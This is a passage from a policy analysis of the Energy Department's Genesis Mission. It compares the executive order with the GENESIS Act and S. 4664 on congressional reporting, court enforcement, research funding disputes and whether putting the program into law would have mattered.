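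Copying the order into law would work worst for oversight. The order's annual report goes to the president through the science adviser and the budget director. The GENESIS Act would not change this, so Congress would be writing into law a report it had no right to receive. Committees could still hold hearings, as they can now. Gil testified to Congress about Genesis on 10 December 2025, according to the title page of *Testimony of Dr. Darío Gil, Under Secretary for Science* (Gil, 2025). But a hearing depends on a chairman wanting one, while S. 4664 would have required a report to Congress every year.

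Courts could do little to enforce the program under either method. The order states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, and the GENESIS Act would adopt that disclaimer along with the rest of the order. S. 4664 had no such disclaimer, so in principle somebody could have sued if DOE never set up the program. That person would have needed to show a concrete personal injury, which is difficult when the complaint is that a government research program doesn't exist. The Supreme Court also held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) that courts can compel an agency only to take a specific action that the law requires. A court might therefore have ordered DOE to establish the program if it missed the 180-day deadline, but could not have ordered it to evaluate AI risks thoroughly.

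A better bill could combine the two approaches. It would keep the order's platform and its more sensible definition of a model, send the annual report to Congress, and require testing of DOE's own models. The GENESIS Act has attracted little interest so far. AIP's *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act* (2025) lists two Republican cosponsors and no Democrats, and PolicySoup's *GENESIS Act* (2025) showed the bill still in the House Science Committee in July 2026, with no recorded activity.

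### Gil's request for a law

Gil has said that an executive order is not enough. In Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), published on 5 June, he said that to last, Genesis needed more money for science and a bipartisan law codifying the mission. He said he was having "very active discussions" with members of both chambers.

The GENESIS Act was six months old by then and had no Democratic support, so it was not the law he described. No bipartisan bill to codify Genesis seems to have followed by early December. Agreement should be possible, since committees in both chambers approved their 2024 bills on AI at DOE by voice vote. But Democrats might want a risk program or stronger reporting in return, and members of both parties might ask what the law would cost.

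Gil's request is good evidence that the people running Genesis think a statute would be useful. He has an interest in protecting his own program, but that also makes his view informative, because officials would have less reason to seek a law if they could rely on their successors to continue Genesis.

### The dispute over research funds

In November 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) said that Gil had disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the Genesis Mission.

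Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as diversion. Genesis has relied mostly on DOE's ordinary budget and existing projects. If an accelerator group gets the same grant as before under a Genesis label, no one has lost funding. But if a manager closes a competition for chemistry grants and opens one for AI in chemistry, a chemist with no use for AI has lost a chance at funding, even though the money stayed in chemistry.

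Gil's critics have a reasonable concern about the second case. IFP warned DOE not to commit all its resources to Genesis, because some fields lack the data or instruments that AI needs. Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Axios that the goal of strengthening American science was hard to reconcile with four decades of declining public spending on research. His complaint is broader, and Gil partly shares it, since he also wants Congress to provide more money.

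The total value of the Genesis awards does not show whether DOE moved money from other research to the mission. That would require comparing what each research program spent on work outside Genesis before and after the mission began. The annual report under S. 4664 would have supplied half of this information, because it would have had to cover spending on each program in section 4. The president's report does not have to cover spending. Neither version of the bill would have stopped DOE from moving money within its ordinary budgets.

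### How much codification mattered

There is a strong case that codification mattered little. DOE got a national AI program, a new AI office, new computers and nearly 300 projects without S. 4664. Genesis went further in its first year than FASST ever did, and it has the president's personal backing, which an authorization cannot provide.

The 2021 law on AI research at DOE supports the same conclusion. It required the secretary to coordinate across a long list of offices (Counsel Stack reproduces the list), but three and a half years later Manchin and Murkowski still thought DOE needed a centralized program.

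The new administration could easily change whatever it disliked or did not care about. DOE has had three versions of its technology office since 2019, all created by executive decision. The name FASST, the risk program, the emphasis on underrepresented groups and the expected reports to Congress are gone, and none of these changes required a vote in Congress. A president who takes office in January 2029 could do the same to Genesis on the first day.

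Almost any administration that favored AI would have supported the computers and data, so a statute would have added little protection for them. It would have mattered most for the duties that the next administration did not want, above all evaluating risks and reporting to Congress. But S. 4664 would have let the department meet those duties with little substantive work. Its drafters could easily have added a deadline for the risk taxonomy and a minimum number of model tests each year.
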